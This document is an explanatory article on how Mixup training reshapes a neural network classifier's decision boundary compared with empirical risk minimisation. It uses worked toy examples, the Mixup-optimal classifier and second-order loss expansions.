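# How Mixup training changes a classifier's decision boundary compared with empirical risk minimisation

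## Empirical risk, decision boundaries and the Mixup procedure

Mixup is a method for training neural network classifiers on weighted averages of pairs of training examples, with the same weights applied to the inputs and the labels. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *mixup* as an alternative to empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard practice of minimising a model's average loss on the training examples themselves. Both methods produce a classifier that divides the space of possible inputs among the classes, and the decision boundary is the surface that separates the classes. The two methods can produce boundaries that differ in position, in shape, and in how abruptly the predicted probabilities change across them.

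### Classifiers and their boundaries

A neural network classifier takes an input x, say the pixel values of an image, and computes one real number, a logit, for each of K classes. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, which is also the one with the highest logit, since the exponential preserves order. Training needs a score for how badly the probabilities fit a label, and the usual choice is cross-entropy, which gives an example of class y a loss of −log p_y. The loss is 0.01 when the true class has a probability of 0.99, 0.69 when it has a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when it has a probability of 0.01. Cross-entropy is a sound choice because its average over the true distribution of the data reaches its minimum exactly when the model's probabilities equal the true class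 probabilities, a result that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) restate in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs at which the two logits are equal. With more than two classes, this set separates predictions only where the two tied logits are higher than all the others. For inputs with two features, the boundary is a curve that can be drawn. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 values, so the boundary is a 3,071-dimensional surface, and any picture of it is a slice or a projection.

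The margin of a training point is its distance from the decision boundary, which *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) defines as the smallest displacement of the point that results in a tie between class scores. Some authors also use "margin" for the gap between the top two logits. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) rightly distinguishes the two, because one is a distance between inputs and the other a difference between outputs. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that doubling the weights of a network's last layer changes the logit gaps without changing any predictions. This rescaling doesn't affect the input-space margin, but computing that margin exactly for a deep network is NP-complete, so experimenters approximate it.

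The Bayes-optimal classifier is the standard for judging whether a decision boundary is in the right place. It chooses the most probable class at every input, which gives it the lowest possible error on the true data distribution. In a few artificial cases, its boundary has a formula. Oh and Yun (2023), in *Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries*, use two equally common Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, with covariance matrices proportional to the same Σ. The optimal boundary is then a hyperplane perpendicular to Σ⁻¹μ, though even the optimal classifier makes mistakes where the clouds overlap.

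### What the empirical risk leaves open

Ideally one would minimise the expected loss over the true distribution of inputs and labels. Nobody has that distribution, only a sample of n examples, and ERM puts the sample in its place:

R(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This sum depends on f only through its values at the n training inputs. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (Medina, Honeine and colleagues, 2026) describes the empirical distribution as having no support in the regions between the samples. The network's outputs there have no direct effect on the loss.

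Suppose a line has one example of class A at −1 and one of class B at +1, and the model is p(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w(x − t))), where t is the boundary and w sets its steepness. With the boundary at 0, midway between the points, and w = 10, the average cross-entropy is 0.000045. Moving the boundary to 0.5, much nearer to B, and raising w to 20 lowers the average to 0.000023. For any boundary between the two points, increasing w brings the loss as close to zero as one likes, so the loss barely constrains where the boundary lies but favours a steep one. Guo and colleagues describe the same effect in full-sized networks, where cross-entropy can still fall if confidence rises after the network classifies almost all its training examples correctly.

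Modern networks can learn far stranger solutions than a shifted threshold. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) randomised the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. An Inception network trained on these labels reached 100% accuracy on the training images but only about 10%, the chance level, on the test images. They also showed that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. A classifier can therefore have very low empirical risk even if its decision boundary is useless everywhere except at the training points.

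In practice trained networks do much better than that, so something other than the value of the loss must narrow the choice. For linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent on the logistic loss is known to tend towards the boundary with the largest margin. What narrows the choice for deep networks is less settled, and chance plays a part. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their random seeds. On CIFAR-10, with initial weights, data order and dropout all varying and a batch size of 128, test accuracy averaged 86.0% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Networks with nearly equal accuracy can still disagree about individual inputs, and wherever two networks predict different classes their boundaries differ too, so ERM does not determine a single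 boundary.

### Putting weight between the points

One remedy is to train on more than the points. In 2000 Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, proposed replacing each point mass of the empirical distribution with a small density around the example, its vicinity. The vicinal risk is

R_vic(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∫ ℓ(f(x), yᵢ) dPᵢ(x)

where Pᵢ is the density around xᵢ. If Pᵢ is a Gaussian of width σ, minimising this risk amounts to training on noisy copies of each input with the label left alone.

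Setting σ to exactly zero gives ERM, but letting σ shrink towards zero gives a different result. With a linear classifier, separable data and a loss that counts errors, every line that separates the classes has an empirical risk of zero, so ERM gives no basis for choosing among them. If each point has a Gaussian vicinity, every line has some risk, because the tail of each Gaussian extends across it. For small σ, almost all of this risk comes from the points nearest to the line. As σ approaches zero, the best line is therefore the one farthest from its nearest points, which is the maximum-margin solution of a support vector machine. Chapelle and colleagues credit the proof to Tong and Koller.

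Zhang and colleagues saw two remaining limitations. First, someone has to choose the vicinity, and choosing well requires knowledge of the domain. Slight rotations and mirror images suit photographs of animals, but mirroring would ruin handwritten letters. Second, every point in an example's vicinity carries that example's label, so the method cannot represent the space between classes, where the decision boundary has to lie.

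### The Mixup procedure

Mixup builds the vicinity out of the other training examples. Write each label as a one-hot vector, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Draw two examples at random, draw a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1, and form

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Suppose the first example is the point (2, 6), of class A, the second is (10, 2), of class B, and λ is 0.7. The mixed input is (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10, 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2) = (4.4, 4.8), and the mixed label is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Cross-entropy extends to such labels as a weighted sum, here −0.7 log p_A − 0.3 log p_B. Predicting A with probability 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 on a real example of A, but 1.39 on this mixed point. The lowest possible loss on the mixed point is 0.61, reached by predicting 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Mixup therefore penalises confident predictions between the classes. As λ goes from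 1 to 0, the target changes linearly from A to B, with a tie at the midpoint (6, 4). If these were the only two examples, the boundary of a classifier that matched every target would pass through that midpoint. With thousands of examples, segments from many pairs pass close to one another carrying different labels, so the boundary's position is harder to predict.

The mixing weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric about one half. The parameter α controls how far the mixed points lie from real ones. With α = 1, all values of λ are equally likely. With α = 0.2, about two thirds of the draws fall within 0.1 of either 0 or 1, so most mixed images are one photograph with a faint trace of another. With α = 32, the standard deviation of λ is only 0.06, and nearly all mixed images are close to an even blend. Zhang and colleagues used 0.2 and 0.4 on ImageNet, a collection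 of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and 1 on CIFAR-10. They used values up to 32 in experiments with deliberately corrupted labels.

As α tends to 0, λ is almost always 0 or 1, so mixed points coincide with real ones and the Mixup loss becomes the empirical risk. As with σ, however, the exact minimiser need not converge to that of ERM. For any α above zero, some weight remains on every segment between examples, so a model flexible enough to fit each point separately still has targets to match there, even if training would rarely sample them.

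A training step needs only a few lines of code. The program takes a batch of examples, makes a shuffled copy of it, draws one λ for the whole batch, and mixes each example with its counterpart in the copy. The network then computes its predictions on the mixed inputs, and an ordinary gradient update reduces the cross-entropy against the mixed labels. Over the whole of training this approximates a double sum, which Medina and colleagues write as

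R_mix(f) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E_λ[ℓ(f(λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ), λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ)]

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, ERM evaluates the network at 50,000 points. The Mixup objective covers about 1.25 billion line segments.

Mixup can produce the same classifier as ERM even though its training set is so different. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, show this for a linear model with an intercept and squared loss. The error on a mixed point is then the same mixture of the errors on the two points it combines, and the Mixup loss works out to a multiple of the ERM loss plus a penalty on the average error. The average error is already zero at the ERM solution, so both methods arrive at the same weights. Hanselle and colleagues also give a dataset on which Mixup changes the weights of a linear model trained with cross-entropy, and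 another on which it changes the weights under squared loss when the model uses x² in place of x. Any effect of Mixup on a boundary must therefore come from the loss, from the nonlinearity of the model, or from both.

Zhang and colleagues found in preliminary runs that blending three or more examples, with weights from a Dirichlet distribution (the extension of the Beta to several weights), brought no further gain and required more computation. Blending only examples of the same class did not produce Mixup's gains either. On CIFAR-10, taking the better of two regularisation settings for each method, test error was 5.18% for ERM, 4.24% for Mixup and 5.23% for same-class mixing of random pairs. Same-class mixing adds blended inputs within each class but creates no targets between classes.

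Another variant in that comparison mixed inputs across classes but gave each blend the full label of the nearer original input, so the target jumped from A to B at the midpoint. Its error was 5.17%, no better than ERM. Like Mixup, this variant has targets on both sides of the midpoint, and it lacks only the gradual change of label, which suggests that the gradual change accounts for much of the benefit. This evidence comes from one architecture on one dataset. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error on such rates is about 0.2 percentage points, which could account for the differences among the unsuccessful variants but not the gap between them and Mixup.

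### Three meanings of "smooth"

Papers on Mixup routinely report that it makes decision boundaries smoother, and they do not all mean the same thing.

A "smooth" decision boundary most often means one across which class probabilities change gradually. Zhang and colleagues write of boundaries that "transition linearly from class to class", and Medina and colleagues contrast the sharp, confident separations of ERM with the transition regions of Mixup. *DReS* (2025), which compares Mixup with a rival regulariser on a spiral-shaped toy dataset, calls one decision surface smoother than another because the contour lines of its output are more widely spaced. Boundary thickness measures this property as the distance over which the gap between two class probabilities stays within a chosen range.

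Boundary curvature is how strongly the decision surface bends, regardless of the probabilities on either side. Paiton and colleagues measure it at a boundary point by the principal curvatures, one for each direction along the surface, where zero means locally flat. They did not test Mixup, but in their experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs perturbed to cause errors, gave flatter boundaries than standard training of the same architecture.

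The remaining sense is fragmentation. Li and colleagues draw a line segment between two random training points, count the stretches on which the predicted class stays the same, and average this count over many pairs. A high region count means that the class regions are broken into many pieces along such lines. Fragmentation is separate from the shape of the pieces, and *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) likewise distinguishes disconnected regions from regions that are connected but complex.

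Temperature scaling, a common way of correcting overconfident classifiers after training, changes only the predicted probabilities. It multiplies every logit by the same positive number β. For two classes with logits 2 and 0, the leading class has a probability of 0.88; with β = 0.25, the logits become 0.5 and 0, and the probability drops to 0.62. The order of the logits stays the same at every input, so the predicted class does too, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) stress in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. In this example, the logits change a quarter as fast across the boundary, but the boundary's position, its curvature and the number of regions stay the same.

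Curvature and region count can also vary independently. If class A occupies a disc in the plane and class B occupies everything outside it, the boundary is curved at every point, but there are only two regions. If the classes instead alternate in ten parallel stripes, ten regions are separated by straight lines.

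## The classifier that minimises the Mixup loss

If a model can choose its prediction at every point separately, ERM constrains it only at the training points, whereas the Mixup loss sets a target along every segment between two of them. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2021) derives a formula for the function that minimises the Mixup loss, called the Mixup-optimal classifier. The formula gives the decision boundary that minimises the loss, before any effect of the architecture or optimiser.

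### Averaging the mixed labels

Take a point x and a small ball of radius ε around it. Over all pairs of examples and all mixing weights, some mixed points land in the ball, each with its mixed label. Suppose the classifier predicts the same probabilities θ₁, …, θ_K throughout the ball. A mixed point with a share λ of class i and 1 − λ of class j then adds −λ log θᵢ − (1 − λ) log θⱼ to the loss. Collecting the terms for each class gives

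loss from the ball = −Σᵢ Wᵢ log θᵢ

where Wᵢ is the total share of class i among the labels that land there. The probabilities must sum to 1, so at the minimum a tiny increase in any θᵢ has to lower the loss at the same rate as an increase in any other. That rate is Wᵢ/θᵢ, so each θᵢ is proportional to Wᵢ. Shrinking the ball gives the formula:

hᵢ(x) = lim_{ε→0} Wᵢ(x, ε) / Σₖ Wₖ(x, ε)

The prediction at x is therefore the average of the mixed labels that occur there. If three equally likely mixed points lie near x and their labels give class A weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the best prediction for A is 0.6.

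The Mixup loss is an average over a continuous range of mixed points, so changing a prediction at a single point on a segment usually doesn't change the loss. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore consider only functions whose value at each point equals the limit above, wherever that limit exists. They prove that the best of these functions has a Mixup loss at least as low as that of any continuous function, including neural networks with the usual activation functions.

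A segment counts more in the average if it places more mixed points near x. With α = 1, mixed points spread evenly along each segment, so a segment three times as long puts a third as many of them into a ball of a given size. For other values of α, the count also depends on the density f of the Beta distribution. A segment of length ℓ that passes through x counts in proportion to f(λ)/ℓ, where λ is the mixing weight that produces x.

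### Two examples on a line

Suppose the training set has one example of class A at 0 and one of class B at 1. Only one segment joins them, so the Mixup-optimal probability of A at x is the share of A in the mixed label, 1 − x, and the boundary lies at 0.5. The choice of α makes no difference because it changes how often training samples each point but not the label there. *Epsilon Consistent Mixup* (2021) generalises from this case, describing Mixup as encouraging the boundary to lie exactly at the midpoint of any two examples with different labels. With more than two examples, the boundary cannot always pass through all of these midpoints.

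Add a second example of class B at 3 and set α = 1. Two segments now cover the interval from 0 to 1. The segment from 0 to 1 has length 1 and a share 1 − x of A. The segment from 0 to 3 has length 3, so it counts a third as much, and its share of A is 1 − x/3. Normalised, the weights are 3/4 and 1/4:

P(A) = ¾(1 − x) + ¼(1 − x/3) = 1 − 5x/6

This equals one half at x = 0.6. The new example moves the boundary towards B, even though it lies well beyond the nearest B. Between 0 and 1, its blends with the A example are at least two thirds A, and they raise the average share of A there.

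A maximum-margin classifier would keep its boundary at 0.5, because only the nearest points of each class determine it. Mixup reduces the distance from the boundary to the nearest B from 0.5 to 0.4. The effect grows with the number of distant points. With ten B examples at 10 instead of the one at 3, their segments together count as much as the short one, and the boundary moves to 0.91. Adding an A example at −2 to the original data, opposite the B at 3, would make the data symmetric and return the boundary to 0.5. Whether the shift from 0.5 to 0.6 helps depends on the true distribution. If the two classes were equally common, with Gaussian distributions of equal variance around 0 and 2, the Bayes-optimal boundary would be at 1, and 0.6 would be closer to it than 0.5.

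The weighting by length is needed because, with uniform mixing weights, a longer segment has fewer mixed points near any given location. With this weighting, a boundary at 0.6 minimises the loss. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (Baena, Drumetz and Gripon, 2022) gives a formula for one-dimensional data with α = 1 that instead averages the labels of all segments through a point equally, which would put the boundary at 0.75.

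In this three-point example, unlike the two-point one, α also affects the position of the boundary. The crossing between 0 and 1 is at 0.56 for α = 2 and at 0.63 for α = 0.2, and it approaches 0.5 as α grows. As α tends to 0, the Mixup-optimal boundary converges to (3 − √3)/2, or about 0.634, although the empirical risk would allow any boundary between 0 and 1. Mixed points inside the two segments become rare in this limit, but their densities on both segments fall together, and the average depends only on the ratio of those densities.

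The shift also depends on the labels changing linearly. If each blend instead took the full label of its nearer endpoint, the boundary would return to 0.5, because between 0.5 and 1 the short segment, labelled B, would have a weight of 3/4 and the long one, labelled A, a weight of 1/4. Sohn, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *GenLabel*, report a related effect in two dimensions. They trained a linear softmax classifier on three points of different classes, at (−5, 5), (5, 5) and (−5, −5). Mixup gave one class a much smaller margin than standard training did. When they kept the mixed inputs but made the labels follow a steep S-shaped curve between the endpoints, the margin became larger than under standard training.

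A larger margin does not guarantee better accuracy. Sohn and colleagues compared the two labelling rules for logistic regression on 160 small tabular datasets, after removing blends whose nearest real example belonged to a third class. The S-shaped labels gave higher accuracy on 87 datasets, equal accuracy on 23 and lower accuracy on 50. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that labelling each blend by its nearer endpoint did no better than ERM. Linear labels can improve a deep network even if they move the boundary away from the maximum-margin position.

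### Jumps in the exact solution

The classifier that minimises the Mixup loss need not be continuous. Chidambaram and colleagues show this with α = 1 and four points arranged in a cross: class A at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and class B at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Blends of the two A examples lie on the vertical segment between them and have the label A, while blends of the two B examples lie on the horizontal segment and have the label B. The segments cross at the origin, where both labels count equally, so the optimal probability of each class is one half. Everywhere else on the vertical segment the probability of A is 1, and everywhere else on the horizontal segment it is 0, so the classifier is discontinuous at the origin. ERM never requires such a jump when the classes are separate, because its minimiser is constant on each class and unconstrained everywhere else.

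The remaining four segments each join an A to a B and have ties at their midpoints, (±½, ±½). The exact solution therefore has ties at only five points, and the loss sets no target off the segments. A continuous classifier could fill in the rest of the plane with, for example, a boundary along the two diagonals, which pass through all five points.

A continuous network can approximate the jump at the origin by matching the targets outside a small disc around it and outputting intermediate values inside. With a disc of radius 0.05, only 5% of the blends on the two crossing segments fall inside. A smaller disc adds less to the loss, but the output must change more steeply within it. A flexible enough network can therefore bring its loss arbitrarily close to the minimum but never reach it. Chidambaram and colleagues represent such approximations by averaging labels over a ball of fixed radius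 ε instead of letting ε shrink to zero. The resulting function is always continuous.

The probabilities can also jump at training points. In the earlier example, with A at 0, B at 1 and 3, and α = 1, the probability of A falls to 1/6 as x approaches 1 from the left. Just to the right of 1 it is 4/15, because the segment from 0 to 1 has ended and the one from 1 to 3 has begun. At exactly 1 it is 0.

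That last value follows from pairs in which an example is paired with itself. Among n examples, a given example is paired with itself with probability 1/n², and every blend of that pair is the example itself. Any other pair spreads its blends along a segment, so the probability that one lands within ε of the example vanishes as ε shrinks, and only the self-pair remains in the limit. Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that, for every continuous mixing distribution and any finite dataset whose classes share no inputs, the Mixup-optimal classifier assigns every training example to its own class with probability 1.

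The guarantee covers only the training points, not their surroundings. With α = 2, the Beta density falls to zero at both ends, so the two segments that end at the B example at 1 contribute almost nothing near it. The segment from 0 to 3 also passes through 1, where its label is two thirds A. The Mixup-optimal classifier then predicts A from 0.97 to 1.09, except at 1 itself. As α grows, this stretch widens towards the interval from 0.75 to 1.5. Raising α brings the first boundary closer to the maximum-margin position but also breaks the line into more pieces.

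In practice, self-pairs are not enough to make a network classify a single point differently from its surroundings. Drawing pairs independently produces one self-pair per pass through the data on average. Programs usually shuffle within a batch instead, which produces about one per batch, or less than 1% of the blends with a batch size of 128. A continuous network that classifies the example at 1 correctly must also assign that class to some neighbourhood of it, where the average label favours the other class. Chidambaram and colleagues use this effect to build a three-point dataset on which a trained network misclassifies one of its training examples.

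### Away from the segments

In one dimension, the segments between training points cover the whole range of the data. In two or more dimensions they have no area or volume, so almost every possible input lies on none of them, and the exact minimiser alone does not determine how the model classifies such an input. For example, a test photograph with 3,072 values will practically never be an exact blend of two training photographs.

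Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, close this gap by changing the method. In d dimensions they mix d + 1 points at a time, so that the blends fill a volume, and they combine only points within a fixed distance of one another. The corresponding formula then holds at almost every blended point, even when the loss is minimised over all functions. For small colour photographs this would mean mixing 3,073 images at once, which they acknowledge is impractical. They conjecture that mixing two is enough in practice because the structure of neural networks extends the constraints on the segments to nearby points.

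In high dimensions the segments also rarely meet. Two random lines in a plane almost always cross, but in three or more dimensions they almost always miss each other. If segments meet only at shared endpoints, there are no conflicting labels to average, so the Mixup-optimal classifier matches the mixed label exactly on every segment, and each segment between an A and a B has its tie at the midpoint. The exact formula then no longer includes the conflict that moved the boundary to 0.6 on the line. That conflict can still affect a real network, which has to give similar outputs at nearby points on different segments. The average over a ball of fixed radius is therefore probably a better guide to a real network's behaviour than the limit of that average.

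The minimum loss shows whether such conflicts exist. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* that, for balanced classes and α = 1, the Mixup loss cannot fall below (C − 1)/(2C), where C is the number of classes. This is because two randomly drawn examples belong to different classes with probability (C − 1)/C, and the lowest possible cross-entropy on a blend of two classes, averaged over the mixing weight, is one half. With ten classes the bound is 0.45, whereas the ERM loss can approach 0. A classifier reaches the bound only if it matches the label of every mixed point. If class A has a point at 0 and class B has points at 1 and 3, matching every label would give a loss of 0.22, but the segments between the points overlap, so no classifier can match every label and the minimum loss is 0.30.

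Getting closer to the minimum of the Mixup loss can reduce test accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 passes through the data, without other augmentation. With Mixup, test accuracy began to fall after about 200 passes while the training loss was still decreasing. They saw no such decline with ERM. The Mixup-optimal classifier is therefore better read as showing the direction in which the loss pulls a network than as predicting the best place to stop.

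### A model with two parameters

So far the model could choose its prediction at every point separately. Hanselle and colleagues built their cross-entropy counterexample, in which Mixup and ERM have different minimisers, on a logistic model with one input and only two parameters, an intercept b and a slope w:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + wx)))

The dataset has four examples at x = −1, one labelled 1 and three labelled 0, and four at x = 1, three labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The labels are noisy because identical inputs carry different labels. The ERM solution reproduces the observed frequencies of label 1, ¼ at x = −1 and ¾ at x = 1, which requires b = 0 and w = log 3, or about 1.099.

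The gradient of the Mixup loss is zero at a minimum. A mixed point at u with label t contributes u(p(u) − t) to the gradient with respect to the slope. Pairs with the same input contribute nothing on average, since the model already predicts the right frequencies at −1 and 1. For pairs with opposite inputs and α = 1, u is uniform between −1 and 1, and the average label is the straight line ½ + u/4. The logistic curve meets this line at −1, 0 and 1, but lies above it between 0 and 1 and below it between −1 and 0. At u = 0.5, the model predicts 0.634 and the average label is 0.625. The average of u(p(u) − t) over the labels at u is therefore positive at every u other than −1, 0 and 1. The gradient is then positive, so a smaller slope lowers the Mixup loss.

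The proof compares the two losses directly, without a training run, so random initialisation or early stopping cannot explain the difference. The difference comes from the curvature of the logistic function and does not arise for a linear model with squared loss. The Mixup gradient is zero at a slope of about 1.087, which lowers the prediction at x = 1 only slightly, from 0.750 to 0.748.

Mixup and empirical risk minimisation both put the boundary at x = 0. Reflecting the inputs about 0 and swapping the labels gives back the same dataset, so each method's single best solution must also be unchanged by this operation, and its intercept must be 0. Mixup only makes the probabilities change slightly more gradually across the boundary.

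In another example by Hanselle and colleagues, with squared loss and the predictor b + wx², Mixup does shift the decision boundaries. The data, written as (x, label), are (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). ERM fits them exactly with b = 0 and w = 1. Hanselle and colleagues show that the Mixup gradient is not zero at this solution, since blends of −1 and 1 carry the label 1 even where x² is close to 0. Solving for the Mixup minimum with α = 1 gives b = 17/48 and w = 45/64. If an output above one half counts as class 1, the boundaries move inwards from ±0.71 to ±0.46. Both solutions classify all three training points correctly, but the margin around the example at 0 is about a third smaller with Mixup.

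## Mixup as standard training plus penalties on slope and curvature

The Mixup-optimal classifier assumes a model that can choose its prediction at every point. Two analyses cover differentiable models in general by rewriting the Mixup loss as an ERM loss with extra terms. *On Mixup Regularization* (Carratino, Cissé and colleagues, 2020) treats Mixup as ERM on data shrunk towards its mean, with random noise added. *How Does Mixup Help Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) expands the loss around the original training points, which yields terms in the model's first and second derivatives with respect to the input. Both analyses drop all terms beyond second order, so their conclusions depend on how good that approximation is.

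### Shrunken data and structured noise

Every pair of examples occurs in both orders, so one can always list the example with the larger weight first without changing the Mixup loss. That weight, θ, lies between ½ and 1 and follows the upper half of the Beta(α, α) distribution. Let θ̄ be its mean, and let x̄ and ȳ be the mean input and mean label of the training set. The mixed points in which example i comes first then have the average

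x′ᵢ = x̄ + θ̄(xᵢ − x̄)

y′ᵢ = ȳ + θ̄(yᵢ − ȳ)

Each of these mixed points equals the shrunken pair (x′ᵢ, y′ᵢ) plus zero-mean noise in both the input and the label. The Mixup loss is therefore exactly the ERM loss on the shrunken pairs, averaged over this noise.

With α = 1, θ is uniform between ½ and 1, so its mean θ̄ is 3/4. In a balanced binary problem, the mean label is 0.5, and a label of 1 becomes 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.875. With ten balanced classes, the true class gets 0.775 and each of the others gets 0.025. Label smoothing, which blends each label with a fixed distribution over the classes, has the same effect at strength 1 − θ̄, which is 0.25 for α = 1 and 0.10 for α = 0.2.

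Shrinking the inputs matters more for the boundary's position. If the best boundary for the original data is a circle of radius 4 around the mean, the best boundary for the shrunken data has a radius of 3, but a hyperplane through the mean does not move. In the x² example of Hanselle and colleagues, Mixup moves the boundaries from ±0.71 to ±0.46. Fitting the three shrunken pairs without noise gives ±0.50, so shrinkage accounts for most of the shift.

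The noise is unusual because it affects inputs and labels together. Suppose the data are one example of class 0 at −1 and one of class 1 at 1, with α = 1. The shrunken version of the second example is at 0.75 and has the label 0.875. Half of its mixed points come from pairing it with itself and lie at 1, and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A mixed point at x always has the label (1 + x)/2, so the label noise is always half the input noise.

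Hanselle and colleagues show that, for linear least squares, adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the inputs but not the labels adds a penalty of σ²‖w‖², which pulls every slope towards zero. Mixup also changes the labels, and in the second-order expansion of Carratino and colleagues, the resulting penalty pulls the model towards a slope that is usually not zero. For the logistic loss, it pulls the gradient of the predicted probability towards the slope of a linear regression of the label noise on the input noise. In the two-point example that slope is ½, which would take the probability from 0 to 1 over the distance between the points. For a linear model with squared loss, the penalty is smallest at the ordinary least-squares solution, which explains why Mixup leaves that solution unchanged.

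Carratino and colleagues suggest that this correlation may be why mixing inputs and labels independently works worse than standard Mixup. In *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023) report that using different mixing weights for inputs and labels gives similar performance. The two findings are compatible because, if inputs and labels come from the same pair, the choice of partner keeps their noise correlated even when the weights differ. Matching the weights exactly seems to matter less than the derivation might suggest.

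### Expanding the loss around the training points

The derivation by Zhang, Deng and colleagues is easiest to follow with two classes. Let f(x) be the logit of class 1 minus that of class 0, so that the boundary is where f(x) = 0, and let p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(x))) be the probability of class 1. With a label y of 0 or 1, cross-entropy becomes

ℓ = log(1 + exp(f(x))) − y f(x)

The derivation starts by replacing the mixed labels with unmixed ones. Since ℓ is linear in y, the expected loss stays the same if each mixed input gets the label yᵢ with probability λ and yⱼ otherwise. The example with the larger weight in the input is more likely to supply the label. The weight of the example that supplies the label follows a Beta(α + 1, α) distribution, with a mean of 2/3 for α = 1. In expectation, Mixup is therefore the same as moving each input towards a random partner and keeping its original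 label.

Write s for the partner's weight and r for the partner. The input is then xᵢ + s(r − xᵢ), and the loss is a function of s that one can expand around s = 0, the training point itself:

ℓ(s) ≈ ℓ(0) + s ℓ′(0) + ½ s² ℓ″(0)

Let ∇fᵢ be the gradient of f at xᵢ, and Hᵢ the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. The chain rule gives

ℓ′(0) = (pᵢ − yᵢ) ∇fᵢ·(r − xᵢ)

ℓ″(0) = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) [∇fᵢ·(r − xᵢ)]² + (pᵢ − yᵢ) (r − xᵢ)ᵀHᵢ(r − xᵢ)

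Averaging over partners, weights and training examples turns the Mixup loss into approximately the ERM loss plus three terms:

R₁ = E[s] · (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) ∇fᵢ·(x̄ − xᵢ)

R₂ = ½ E[s²] · (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ∇fᵢᵀCᵢ∇fᵢ

R₃ = ½ E[s²] · (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) trace(CᵢHᵢ)

Here E[s] is α/(2α + 1), and E[s²] is half of that. For α = 1 they are 1/3 and 1/6, and for α = 0.2 they are about 0.14 and 0.07.

The matrix Cᵢ is the average of (r − xᵢ)(r − xᵢ)ᵀ over all partners, which equals the covariance matrix of the data plus (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ. The covariance appears because partners come from the data, so Mixup moves inputs furthest along the directions in which the data vary most. If two features have standard deviations of 3 and 1, the covariance part of R₂ penalises the same slope nine times as much along the first feature as along the second. If a corner pixel is black in every training image, mixing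 never changes it, and a slope along that pixel incurs no penalty.

R₁ penalises a logit that rises on the way from the mean of the data to an example of class 1, or falls on the way to an example of class 0. A correct classifier's logit normally changes in these ways, so R₁ usually discourages steepness. But R₁ can also have the opposite sign. *MixupE* (Zou, Verma and colleagues, 2022) reports negative coefficients for some examples and classes early in the training of two residual networks on CIFAR-10, and where a coefficient is negative, Mixup favours a larger gradient. The paper's modified method adds a penalty on the absolute value of a closely related quantity, and it improved ImageNet accuracy by 0.8% over standard Mixup.

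R₂ is never negative. It penalises steep logits whether they rise or fall. The penalty is weighted by p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as the prediction becomes confident, so training points near the boundary contribute most.

At each example, R₃ penalises curvature in one direction and rewards it in the other, and the class determines which. For an example of class 1, pᵢ − yᵢ is negative, so the term falls when f curves upwards around the example and rises when f curves downwards. An upward curve raises the average logit of the displaced inputs, which all carry the label 1. For class 0, the effects are reversed. R₃ therefore does not push the function towards flatness in general, although it is often described as a curvature penalty.

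### How closely the approximations follow the true loss

Carratino and colleagues trained LeNet, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with either the Mixup loss or their approximation of it. They left the Hessian term out of the approximation because it made training numerically unstable. The curves for training loss, test loss and test accuracy were similar over 200 passes through the data. Zhang, Deng and colleagues compared the true and approximate losses on two-moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, using logistic regression and a two-layer network. The loss curves again nearly coincided, but each model in this second test was scored with the loss it was trained on, and two models with similar loss curves may still have different boundaries.

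We can compare the losses directly in the two-point example, with classes at −1 and 1 and α = 1. We set f(x) = wx, so the boundary stays at 0 and only the slope w varies.

| Slope w | ERM loss | Expansion around training points | Expansion around shrunken points | True Mixup loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.436 | 0.440 | 0.440 |
| 3.5 | 0.030 | 0.122 | 0.256 | 0.274 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.458 |

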